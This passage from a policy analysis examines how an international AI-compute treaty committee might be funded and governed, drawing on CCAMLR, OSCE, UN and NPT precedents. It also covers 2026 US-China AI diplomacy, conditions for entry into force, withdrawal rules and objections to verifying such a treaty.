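A revision of the scale can also raise a country's bill sharply. The latest revision raised China's share of World Health Organization (WHO) dues from 15% to 20%, and Beijing resisted a further planned increase in all members' dues, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

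The permanent members of the Security Council also pay extra for UN peacekeeping because of their privileged status. The surcharge is about 19% of their regular share, which brings China's peacekeeping rate for 2026 to 23.8%, according to UN figures. An AI treaty could add a similar surcharge for any state with a guaranteed seat on its council.

### Charging by catch or by computing power

Under CCAMLR's *Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources*, every member of the Antarctic commission paid the same amount for the first five years. Since then, members have paid partly in equal shares and partly according to how much they catch, and they decide the mix by consensus.

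In practice, payments based on catch make up a small part of members' dues. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Administration and Finance 2024* (2024), the United States paid only the basic share of A$149,986 that year, while Norway, the largest krill-fishing nation, paid A$290,104. Catch payments came to about 7% of all dues. Between 2011 and 2016 they averaged 4.5%, or about 0.05% of the estimated value of the catch, according to CCAMLR's 2017 *Report of the Standing Committee on Administration and Finance*.

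Computing capacity could take the place of catch. Each party's payment would be

payment = B × (a ÷ n + (1 − a) × c)

where B is the budget, n the number of parties, a the part of the budget that they split equally, and c the party's share of all the parties' computing capacity. The committee would already have the data, because its register lists every sizeable cluster of chips. CCAMLR was less fortunate. In 2017 it had no way to collect and verify the value of the krill that boats landed.

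Using the register to calculate dues would give governments a new but weak reason to leave chips off it. If the parties raised $100 million a year this way from the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, the charge would be about $5 per chip a year, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. A government that hid chips would almost certainly be doing it for other reasons.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because anyone who knew the formula could work out a party's computing capacity from its bill, including whatever its armed forces had declared. The treaty could instead sort parties into broad classes, much as WAICO plans to do with its postal-union scale, so that each bill would reveal only a range of capacity.

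The parties would also have to decide which country contributes for chips that a company from one country keeps in another. If the host contributes, Malaysia would owe money for chips that American companies keep there, but it could recover the money from those companies. The International Maritime Organization charges its members mainly by the tonnage of the ships they register, so the Marshall Islands, which pays the minimum contribution to the UN, is one of its largest contributors. It can afford this because shipowners pay to register there.

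### Forty parties and $200 million

Suppose 40 parties share a $200 million budget, and one of them has half of their combined computing capacity. The table shows the result under three rules.

| Rule | Highest payment | Lowest payment | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million | $5 million | Small and poor states |
| Half in equal shares, half by computing capacity | $52.5 million | $2.5 million | The party with the most chips, and small states |
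| UN-style limits | $44 million | $2,000 | Rich states with few chips |

If every state paid an equal share, each would owe about the price of 160 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a small sum for the United States but about 8% of Tuvalu's annual economic output. Poor states would stay out, and developers could move there to avoid inspection.

Under the mixed rule, the party with half of the computing capacity pays $50 million based on its chips and $2.5 million as its equal share. It pays 21 times as much as a party with no chips but has the same single seat. Its government would probably also complain that it was paying to have its companies inspected. The equal share of $2.5 million is still far too much for the smallest states.

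The UN-style rule removes that burden and moves part of the cost to countries such as Japan, which would pay at least $13.9 million. Under the mixed rule, Japan would pay only $4.5 million if it had 2% of the computing capacity. The largest payers would give 22,000 times as much as the smallest but would have no more power to block a decision.

The choice of rule would also divide the two leading powers, since China would prefer to pay by computing power and the United States by income. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States has 75% of computing capacity and China 15%. With those shares, the mixed rule would cost the United States $77.5 million and China $17.5 million. The UN-style rule would cost them $44 million each, because China would reach the ceiling in such a small group.

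The amounts depend heavily on how much of the budget is split equally. With CCAMLR's proportions, the party with half of the capacity would pay about $12 million and a party with none would pay $4.6 million, which is not far from equal shares. A fishing treaty for the Baltic Sea split a third of its budget equally and the rest by catch quotas. With those proportions, the same two parties would pay $68 million and $1.7 million.

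CCAMLR's members argued about this in 2024, when they considered how to raise another A$500,000 a year. Most could accept a plan to raise most of the money from fishing. China, which pays for its catch, wanted to raise every source of income by the same proportion and said that higher equal shares were normal in international organisations. Brazil, which pays nothing for catch, preferred to raise equal shares only in line with inflation. Russia saw no justification for an increase. The members did not reach consensus.

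An AI treaty would divide costs more fairly by combining the UN scale with computing capacity and dropping the equal shares. If each measure raised half of the budget, a poor party with no chips would pay as little as $1,000. But a party at the UN ceiling with half of the computing capacity would pay $72 million, or 36% of the total, and the committee could hardly risk offending it. The treaty should therefore cap each party's total payment at perhaps 25%, although this would shift some of the cost to countries with fewer chips.

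### How much the committee would need

Nuclear and chemical inspections give a rough idea of the cost. In the mid-2020s the IAEA spent about €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, and the OPCW's whole budget was about €85 million. Those amounts are very roughly $185 million and $100 million, so $200 million seems a plausible starting budget for a committee that mostly checked records and made periodic visits.

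The $200 million would not be enough for the permanent access to chips that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have at first. Keeping two inspectors in a data centre around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts, leave and training. If each costs $250,000 a year, including travel and overheads, the site costs $2.5 million a year. Permanent teams at 40 sites would use half of the $200 million. At 500 sites, the number of systems in Pilz and colleagues' sample, they would cost $1.25 billion.

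Specialists and equipment could add much more to the cost. Hiring 200 leading machine-learning researchers at competitive salaries of, say, $1 million each would use up the entire $200 million. Fitting a $100 sensor to each of 20 million chips would have a one-time cost of $2 billion. These figures are guesses, and the real ones depend mainly on how soon sensors could replace people. There is therefore a financial as well as a technical reason to fund verification research early.

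Even $1.25 billion is not much by the industry's standards. It would have bought about 40,000 H100s in 2025, less than half the number a single large data centre can hold. Data centre operators could pay for the inspectors and equipment on their own sites, as states with chemical weapons do. The parties would then pay for the shared work of tracking chips, analysing satellite images and investigating suspected breaches.

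### Who approves the budget

If the budget needs consensus, any party can cut off the committee's funding without objecting to a single inspection. The OSCE nearly lost its funding this way. Each of its 57 states can block the annual budget, and it worked without an approved one from 2021 until March 2026, according to Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*. It kept running on "provisional twelfths", a rule that let it spend one twelfth of its last approved budget each month. The finance article of CCAMLR's convention has no such fallback.

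Provisional twelfths kept the OSCE open, but Kantaria found that they made long-term planning difficult. Because prices kept rising, they also cut the OSCE's budget in real terms every year that members disagreed. An AI committee would also have a growing workload. If the number of chips it monitored rose by half each year, after five years the same budget would have to cover more than seven times as many.

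The next budget passed on time but hardly grew. In early November 2026, Russia's envoy said that both Russia and the United States opposed an increase, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE’s Budget*, 2026). On 27 November, the members adopted the 2027 budget by consensus (OSCE, 2026). The envoy said that the total was €123.2 million, an increase of 0.1%, and that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its objections (Мамров, *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, 2026).

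He added that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions, which observe elections and report on human rights, would stay at its 2026 level. Moscow questions these institutions' political activities. This is Russia's own account, but it shows how a government can use a budget veto to limit funding for the staff who investigate it.

A consensus rule can also let any party block small items of spending. CCAMLR recorded that in October 2025 its members adopted a budget for 2026 but could not agree to spend A$12,000 on sending its science manager to meetings of two other organisations. A party to an AI treaty could likewise accept the total but object to the money for satellite images, or for travel to its own data centres. The parties should therefore approve only a total and a few broad headings, and let the director decide how to spend the money.

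Majority voting would solve only part of the problem, because a government that loses the vote may still not pay. The UN can adopt its budget by a two-thirds majority, yet it has been short of cash for years. Guterres told members in January 2026 that unpaid dues had reached a record of about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. The UN's core budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, which Kantaria notes is 7% less than the year before.

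The UN's rules made the shortage worse. If members owed $100 and paid $80, the UN spent only $80, but the old rules treated the missing $20 as unspent money and credited it against members' next bills. The UN could then collect only $80 towards its next $100, even if everyone paid. In mid-2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The Assembly also approved an annual peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, a cut of 10%.

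A party with a larger share does more damage by not paying. Under the UN-style rule, the United States could withhold 22% of the committee's budget. Under the mixed rule, with 75% of the computing capacity, it could withhold 39%. Making the largest AI power pay most of the costs may be fair, but it also gives that power something close to a veto, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

### Voluntary money

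A committee short of money will be tempted to ask for donations. Voluntary contributions can arrive quickly and don't require hostile parties to agree, but donors usually choose what to pay for. The WHO gets most of its income this way, and much of it is tied to particular programmes. Kantaria recommends more voluntary funding for the OSCE, but without donors' conditions. This is difficult to achieve because governments have less reason to give if they can't choose the purpose.

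Earmarked money would be especially harmful for an inspectorate. Suppose the committee could afford 100 inspections a year from its regular budget, and the United States offered to pay for another 50, all in countries that buy Chinese chips. Each inspection might be justified, but the pattern would reflect American priorities, and China could reasonably say so. But if the committee turned down the money, it would carry out 50 fewer inspections.

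Donors can also lend staff. Kantaria suggests that the OSCE make more use of secondment, in which a government pays an official to work for the organisation. Secondment would be an easy way for the committee to find machine-learning specialists, but only rich governments could afford to lend many, and the specialists would expect to return to those governments. The committee could use seconded staff for training and research, and pay its inspectors itself.

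Even donations may need every member's agreement. In 2025, CCAMLR's members could not reach consensus on changing the terms of its special fund for marine protected areas. An AI treaty should allow voluntary contributions for research and for helping poorer states comply, but not for inspections or investigations.

### MIRI's two funding clauses

MIRI's September 2025 draft comes close to that rule. Under Article III of the version on the If Anyone Builds It site, all parties pay UN-based dues, and the council sets the minimum and maximum. Parties may also contribute voluntarily to safety research, help for member states and similar cooperative work. The clause does not list inspections, though it does not expressly forbid donations for them.

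The council recommends a budget to the plenary, which can adopt it only if a majority of the parties are present. The article does not state what majority of votes the budget needs, which is a serious omission in a body where poor states would have most of the votes and a few rich ones would pay most of the bills. The council's control over the ceiling gives the rich states only limited protection, because eight of its 15 members could raise the ceiling.

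In the November draft, only the council's members pay, so at first the United States and China would decide the scale between them. If they split $200 million equally, each would pay $100 million. Other parties would pay no dues, which removes one reason for a poor state to stay out. They would still pay for their own registers and national authorities.

Under this clause, the two governments that pay for the committee also govern it, so neither could complain that others were spending its money. But either could stop the committee's work by refusing to agree to a budget, and no third party would be obliged to provide the missing funds. Since proposals lapse without consensus, a dispute over a later budget might leave the old one in force, but a dispute over the first budget would leave the committee with no earlier budget to continue.

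The September clause is better for a committee that has to survive a quarrel between the two powers. If both stopped paying, the committee could still keep about 58% of its income if every other UN member paid its share under the UN scale, whereas the November clause would leave it with none. The November clause might be quicker to agree, since two finance ministries can settle a figure more easily than 193. The parties could start with the November clause and move to the September clause after a few years, provided the treaty fixed the date in advance.

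### Protecting the budget

Automatic renewal is the most useful protection. If the parties cannot agree on a new budget, the old one should continue, with increases for inflation and for growth in the number of monitored chips. A party that wanted a weaker committee would then gain nothing by blocking the budget, and a cut would need a two-thirds majority. The treaty would have to set the first budget.

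It would also have to name the measure of inflation. When CCAMLR's members failed to agree on new income in 2024, the secretariat raised the equal shares in its draft budget by 2.7%, the inflation rate in Hobart, where it is based. Russia wanted to use the Australian rate of 3.8%. The draft still had a deficit of around A$170,000, and the secretariat left a post empty. Raising contributions in line with inflation is therefore not enough if the work grows faster than prices.

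A three-year budget gives opponents one chance to block it instead of three, and lets the director hire people on longer contracts. But nobody can predict the cost of monitoring AI three years ahead. A cheaper sensor might save hundreds of millions of dollars, or a new way of training models over many small sites might require thousands more inspections. The parties could agree on a minimum for three years and add to it annually by majority vote, though a multi-year budget does not ensure that they pay.

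A reserve lets the committee keep working while a party withholds its dues. The United Nations' working capital fund of about $250 million in 2025 would cover less than four weeks of its 2026 budget. CCAMLR's fund of A$1.35 million would last about ten weeks. CCAMLR's members had rejected a proposed limit of eight months' spending as much too high, because governments dislike leaving money unused in an account that isn't theirs.

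An AI committee would need more than either, because the parties that paid the most would also be the most likely suspects. A reserve of $100 million, half a year's spending, could replace a missing $44 million a year for just over two years. It would last only one year if one of the two payers under the November clause stopped paying. The parties could build the reserve by paying an extra tenth of their dues for five years, and keep part of it for urgent investigations so that a suspect couldn't prevent its own inspection by delaying its dues until the committee ran out of money.

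Under the UN Charter, a state normally loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of dues. A large debtor can keep its vote by paying just enough each year to stay below that limit. If the same rule applied to the committee, a party with annual dues of $44 million could stay almost $88 million behind indefinitely without losing its vote.

CCAMLR suspends a member's right to take part in decisions after two consecutive years without payment. Because CCAMLR decides by consensus, suspension removes the member's veto, which is a much harsher penalty than losing one vote among many. In October 2024, nearly five months after the deadline, seven members still owed 15% of that year's dues, but no member owed anything from earlier years. The sums are small, and members may pay for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of this record the penalty explains.

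For an AI treaty, the limit should be closer to six months, with an exception for states that cannot pay because of a disaster or a banking failure. However, suspending the United States or China would remove a government whose cooperation the committee needs. Kantaria warns against excluding states from the OSCE for a similar reason. If the other parties are afraid to suspend a large debtor, the threat of suspension won't pressure it to pay.

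**A levy on developers.** CCAMLR charges fees to those who notify it that they plan to fish. In 2024 it expected these fees to raise A$711,158, more than twice as much as its members' payments for catch. An AI treaty could charge developers for each training run they declare, though a high fee would give them a reason not to declare small runs.

Charging for chips would be easier. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills collect their money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. In 2025 one of them decided to raise £15 million for claims from a single spill, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. A yearly charge of about $10 on each of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips would raise $200 million. A one-off charge of $31 per chip, or 0.1% of the 2025 price of an H100, would raise the same sum from sales of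 6.5 million chips. Collecting the money would be fairly simple because so few companies make these chips.

A mandatory charge gives a company much less influence than a donation would, because the company cannot lawfully withhold it or choose how the committee spends it. But the committee would depend on an industry that it might have to restrict. Its director might hesitate to order a large data centre to shut down, because the committee would lose income. To prevent this, the treaty could fix the total that the charge must raise each year and adjust the rate per chip to meet it. If the number of chips fell, the rate would rise and the budget would stay the same.

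Governments would still have to pass laws to collect the levy, and any government could later repeal its own. The United States matters most, since Congress would have to approve the levy and American companies own a large share of the chips. The treaty should therefore make each party liable for whatever its companies fail to pay.

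## Whether the leading AI states would join and stay

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the committee could supervise frontier AI only in countries whose governments had joined. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes the United States and China as dominating the frontier in models, computing power and applications. On Pilz and colleagues' figures, a treaty would cover about 85% of the measured computing capacity if only China stayed out, 25% if only the United States did, and 10% if both did.

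Supporters of equal seats and consensus argue that they make joining safe. A government that can block any decision has little to fear from membership, and one that stays out loses its say over rules that may affect it anyway. Opponents argue that the leading states have the most to lose from limits on AI and would only accept a body they ran themselves. Scher and colleagues gave their council two seats for roughly this reason. The diplomacy of 2026 gives some evidence on both views.

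### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

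Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. In September, teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

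During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

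On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a data centre could not tell whether an officer approves what its models recommend. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

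None of this creates a supervisory body. Under the incident channel, each government would learn only what the other chose to report.

### Proposals for wider oversight

In May 2026, during the week of Trump's visit to China, OpenAI supported creating an international AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had wanted an agency that could also inspect systems and require audits, but the 2026 list includes neither power.

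On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "consider" a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The 21 countries, which include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Norway and Finland, together have at most about a tenth of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' sample.

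France did not sign that statement, but on 9 November it joined five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

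Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). His term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

| Initiative in 2026 | Supervisory body | Powers | Who stayed out |
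|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, May to November | No | None | Every other state |
| OpenAI's proposal, May | Yes, led by the United States | Benchmarks, information sharing, policy coordination | It is a company's proposal, with no state signatories |
| Statement by 21 countries and the Commission, 22 September | Asks UN members to consider one | Setting standards, verifying compliance, convening states | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India |
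| Paris Call, 9 November | No | None | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Independent oversight of an unspecified kind | Unspecified | It is an appeal to all UN members, with no signatories |

The United States and China stayed out of both multilateral texts, including the Paris Call, which would have placed very little burden on them, so fear of a body with strong powers can't be the whole explanation. They did hold talks with each other that gave no third country a say, and China joined WAICO, which it had founded. This fits the view that leading states avoid bodies run by others.

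The dialogue restricts neither government's AI development, so it does not show whether they would accept supervision from a body they ran. Scher and colleagues' council depends on their accepting it. There is no better evidence that equal seats would attract the leading AI states. WAICO gives every member a seat, but it has mostly attracted states with little computing power.

### What the two governments have said

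Trump told the APEC leaders on 19 November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, reported the same sentence as opposing "globalist" regulation, which would single out international bodies. Either wording would cover a committee able to inspect data centres.

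Trump's government has acted accordingly. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel on AI, which has no inspection powers. In September he had leading AI executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

He has not ruled out limits. In a May interview with Fox News, quoted by Geopolitechs, he said that "we want to have some guardrails" but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing. Inspections are supposed to solve that problem. But he also said that the United States was ahead "by a lot". The country in front gives up more by stopping, and inspections don't change that.

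China's official position is much closer to the proposed committee. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Beijing wants the UN to play the central role and rules to rest on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a few countries. But that position does not commit China to admitting foreign inspectors. Beijing also risks little by supporting a global process as long as American opposition keeps that process from producing binding rules.

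Chinese scholars have been more specific, although they don't speak for the government. AI Safety in China collected several of their views from May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defined. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement between the two powers was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects such as joint exercises and shared terminology. If their views are a guide, China might accept technical checks that it helped design, but would probably reject the US-led body that OpenAI supported.

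### A universal committee or a club that grows

If every state joined the committee, developers could not escape supervision by moving to another country, and a suspect would find it harder to dismiss an inspection as a rival's plot. But a universal committee would take longer to negotiate, and if it had to decide by consensus, it would probably become deadlocked, as the Conference on Disarmament has.

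A club of two or three states could start sooner. In July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban took effect that October, and more than a hundred other states eventually joined. But the three governments had been negotiating on and off for five years. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. An AI treaty that avoided inspections in the same way would lose its most important part. The ban also failed to stop the next two nuclear powers, France and China. Both refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964.

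The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states to take effect. France and China joined only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. An AI treaty could not wait nearly that long for a major developer to join.

States without frontier AI want things that a club might not give them: protection from accidents and attacks that begin elsewhere, and reliable access to models. They cannot take that access for granted. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no say in it and no right of appeal. A government whose users have lost access this way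 has reason to want a seat wherever such decisions are made, even if it trains no models.

Some of these states also have something to offer, such as Dutch lithography machines or access to data centres in Malaysia. If enough of them refused to cooperate, a club of two would have trouble tracking chips outside its own borders. But their leverage is limited. The Netherlands, for example, could hardly withhold lithography machines from the United States for long, because ASML makes the light sources for them in California.

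Chinese experts disagree about this choice. Cai argued that AI governance must include developing countries and cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued in the same month that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective framework. The two views are compatible if the powers start the work and others join later. In July 2026 all UN members met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, the first meeting of its kind according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Such a forum is useful for hearing what other states want, but poorly suited to settling details such as how many inspectors may enter a data centre in Virginia.

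Starting with a few states seems better, provided the treaty fixes in advance when and how others can join. The founders might have two years to run inspections in each other's territory. After that, any state that had passed the necessary laws could join without a vote on its admission, and council elections would begin. If new members needed the founders' consent at that point, the founders would have little reason to give it. Any state asked to admit inspectors during the first two years should get a vote on the rules for inspecting it.

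### Reasons to join

Access to chips is the most obvious inducement. Belfield's proposed trade rule would deny the most advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and similar rules have worked before. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. By late 1996 it had enough ratifications to take effect the following April, with or without the United States and China. Outsiders would have had no seat on the first executive council and no inspectors on the staff, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly to protect their exports. Both governments deposited their ratifications on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. But both had helped to write the convention, and neither regarded chemical weapons as the key to future power.

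An AI treaty that guaranteed chips to every compliant party would appeal most to states that buy chips and least to the two states that matter most. The United States already decides who receives American chips, and the guarantee would take away that discretion. In November 2026 Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres, and Business Standard lists Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the countries affected.

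China might value the guarantee less than it once did. Bessent said the H200, an older Nvidia chip, was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". If he is right, better chips would still be a substantial offer, but Beijing might refuse to depend on a supply the United States could cut off again.

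Access to models might appeal to more governments. The United States could offer parties a guaranteed right to use American models over the internet, without handing over the weights. It would give up less this way than by sharing technology, and such a guarantee would have prevented the Dutch from abruptly losing access in June. But suppliers would need an exception for dangerous models, and a broad exception would make the guarantee worthless.

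A say in the rules appeals to states that expect others to regulate AI anyway, but much less to a government that expects no rules to exist unless it agrees to them. For the United States and China, the main reason to join would be to learn about each other and obtain limits on each other's AI. American officials might accept inspections of data centers in Virginia in return for inspections of data centers in Inner Mongolia. The number of committee seats and the promise of cheap chips would have little effect on whether the two countries made that trade.

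### When the treaty would take effect

A treaty can take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, after ratification by named states, or once its parties account for a certain share of the activity it regulates. WAICO needs only three ratifications, which makes sense for a cooperative body. A treaty that stopped large training runs would put its first parties at a disadvantage if it took effect after so few ratifications.

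Naming states protects the first parties but gives each named state a veto. India and others have used that power to keep the nuclear test ban out of force for thirty years. A share of computing capacity avoids naming anyone, but with capacity so concentrated it has much the same effect:

- If parties must hold more than 25% of capacity, the treaty cannot start without the United States.
- If they must hold more than 85%, it cannot start without China either.
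- If they must hold two thirds, the United States and a few small states could start it alone, and American developers would be bound while Chinese ones were free.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows how such a rule can let the last government needed ask for a lot in return for joining. The protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including rich and formerly communist countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. In 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. Under an AI treaty, the last government needed would be the United States or China.

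The simplest approach for this treaty would be to name both states and have them deposit their ratifications on the same day. American ratification would be harder to obtain, because two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. In 1999 the nuclear test ban received 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the first limits on Soviet and American missiles in 1972. While they waited, the two governments could provisionally apply the least controversial parts, such as notifying each other of large clusters.

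### Leaving

MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the withdrawing state must explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A notice period gives other parties time to respond. They would need that time under an AI treaty, because a government with a large data centre could complete a training run above the treaty's limit within hours of leaving.

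During a year's notice of withdrawal, a government could lawfully prepare by building data centres, buying chips and writing code for a training run that would begin the day the treaty stopped binding it. Its rival would see this and prepare as well. If either leading power gave notice, the treaty would therefore probably start to fail long before the 12 months ended.

Under consensus, the departing party could also block any decision until it left, including a decision to inspect its own data centres. The treaty should suspend a party's right to object as soon as it gives notice of withdrawal, but keep its duty to admit inspectors. Monitoring of any chips it received under the treaty's guarantees could continue after it left. Some older IAEA agreements similarly tie inspections to particular material or equipment for as long as it remains in use.

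North Korea found another loophole in the NPT's notice requirement. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its departure again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained. An AI treaty should state that a suspended notice lapses and that any later withdrawal requires the full 12 months' notice.

Staying is especially uncertain for the United States. Joining may require the votes of 67 senators, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. George W. Bush did so from a missile-defence treaty with Russia, after giving six months' notice in December 2001. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. China seldom leaves treaties, but it does not always comply with them. In 2016 it refused to accept a tribunal's ruling under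 the law of the sea convention, which it had joined twenty years earlier. The United States would at least announce its exit from an AI treaty, whereas China might stay in and keep its veto while ignoring a finding against it.

### The case against a treaty

Critics say that **nobody could verify** an AI treaty. Baker and colleagues' finding that states could probably evade today's technical methods supports them. The usual reply is that inspectors need not catch every violation, only enough to make cheating unattractive. Suppose a government gains G from a secret run that goes unnoticed and loses P if inspectors catch it. If d is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

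d > G ÷ (G + P)

If G is 10 and P is 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough. But if the government believes that the run would give it a decisive lead, G might be 300, and inspectors would have to catch it 91% of the time. The reply therefore works for ordinary commercial or military advantages, but much less well for the superintelligent systems that MIRI wants to prevent. Both leading states also fear that inspectors would leak their secrets, which makes them less willing to allow the checks that would raise the chance of detection.

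History supports the objection that a treaty would be too slow. More than four years passed between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its entry into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a threshold agreed at signature would be about a hundred times too high by the time such a treaty took effect. Governments can move faster after a shock. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by October a convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force. That convention requires states to notify others of an accident but gives nobody the right to inspect a reactor. An AI disaster could produce a similar agreement on reporting within months, but inspections would still need staff, equipment and domestic laws that take years to prepare. Governments that may want a treaty later should therefore start preparing these now.

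Finally, some governments fear that a treaty would let other countries dominate them. If every country stopped training tomorrow, the United States would keep the strongest models and China could not catch up lawfully. India has similarly refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. American critics instead fear that an international authority would gain control over their country's most important industry.

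Both fears helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States give up its bombs before the controls began, and it refused to surrender its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

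Both MIRI drafts apply the same compute limits to the leading powers as to everyone else, which the NPT does not do with warheads. Defenders of an AI treaty can cite this in its favor, and they also argue that without a treaty, the first country to build a far superior AI might dominate the rest with no legal restraint. But equal limits would preserve the existing gaps between countries. To make a freeze acceptable to China, the United States would probably have to let it use the best existing American models, and American officials would be reluctant to give that access to a rival they accuse of using AI for cyberattacks.
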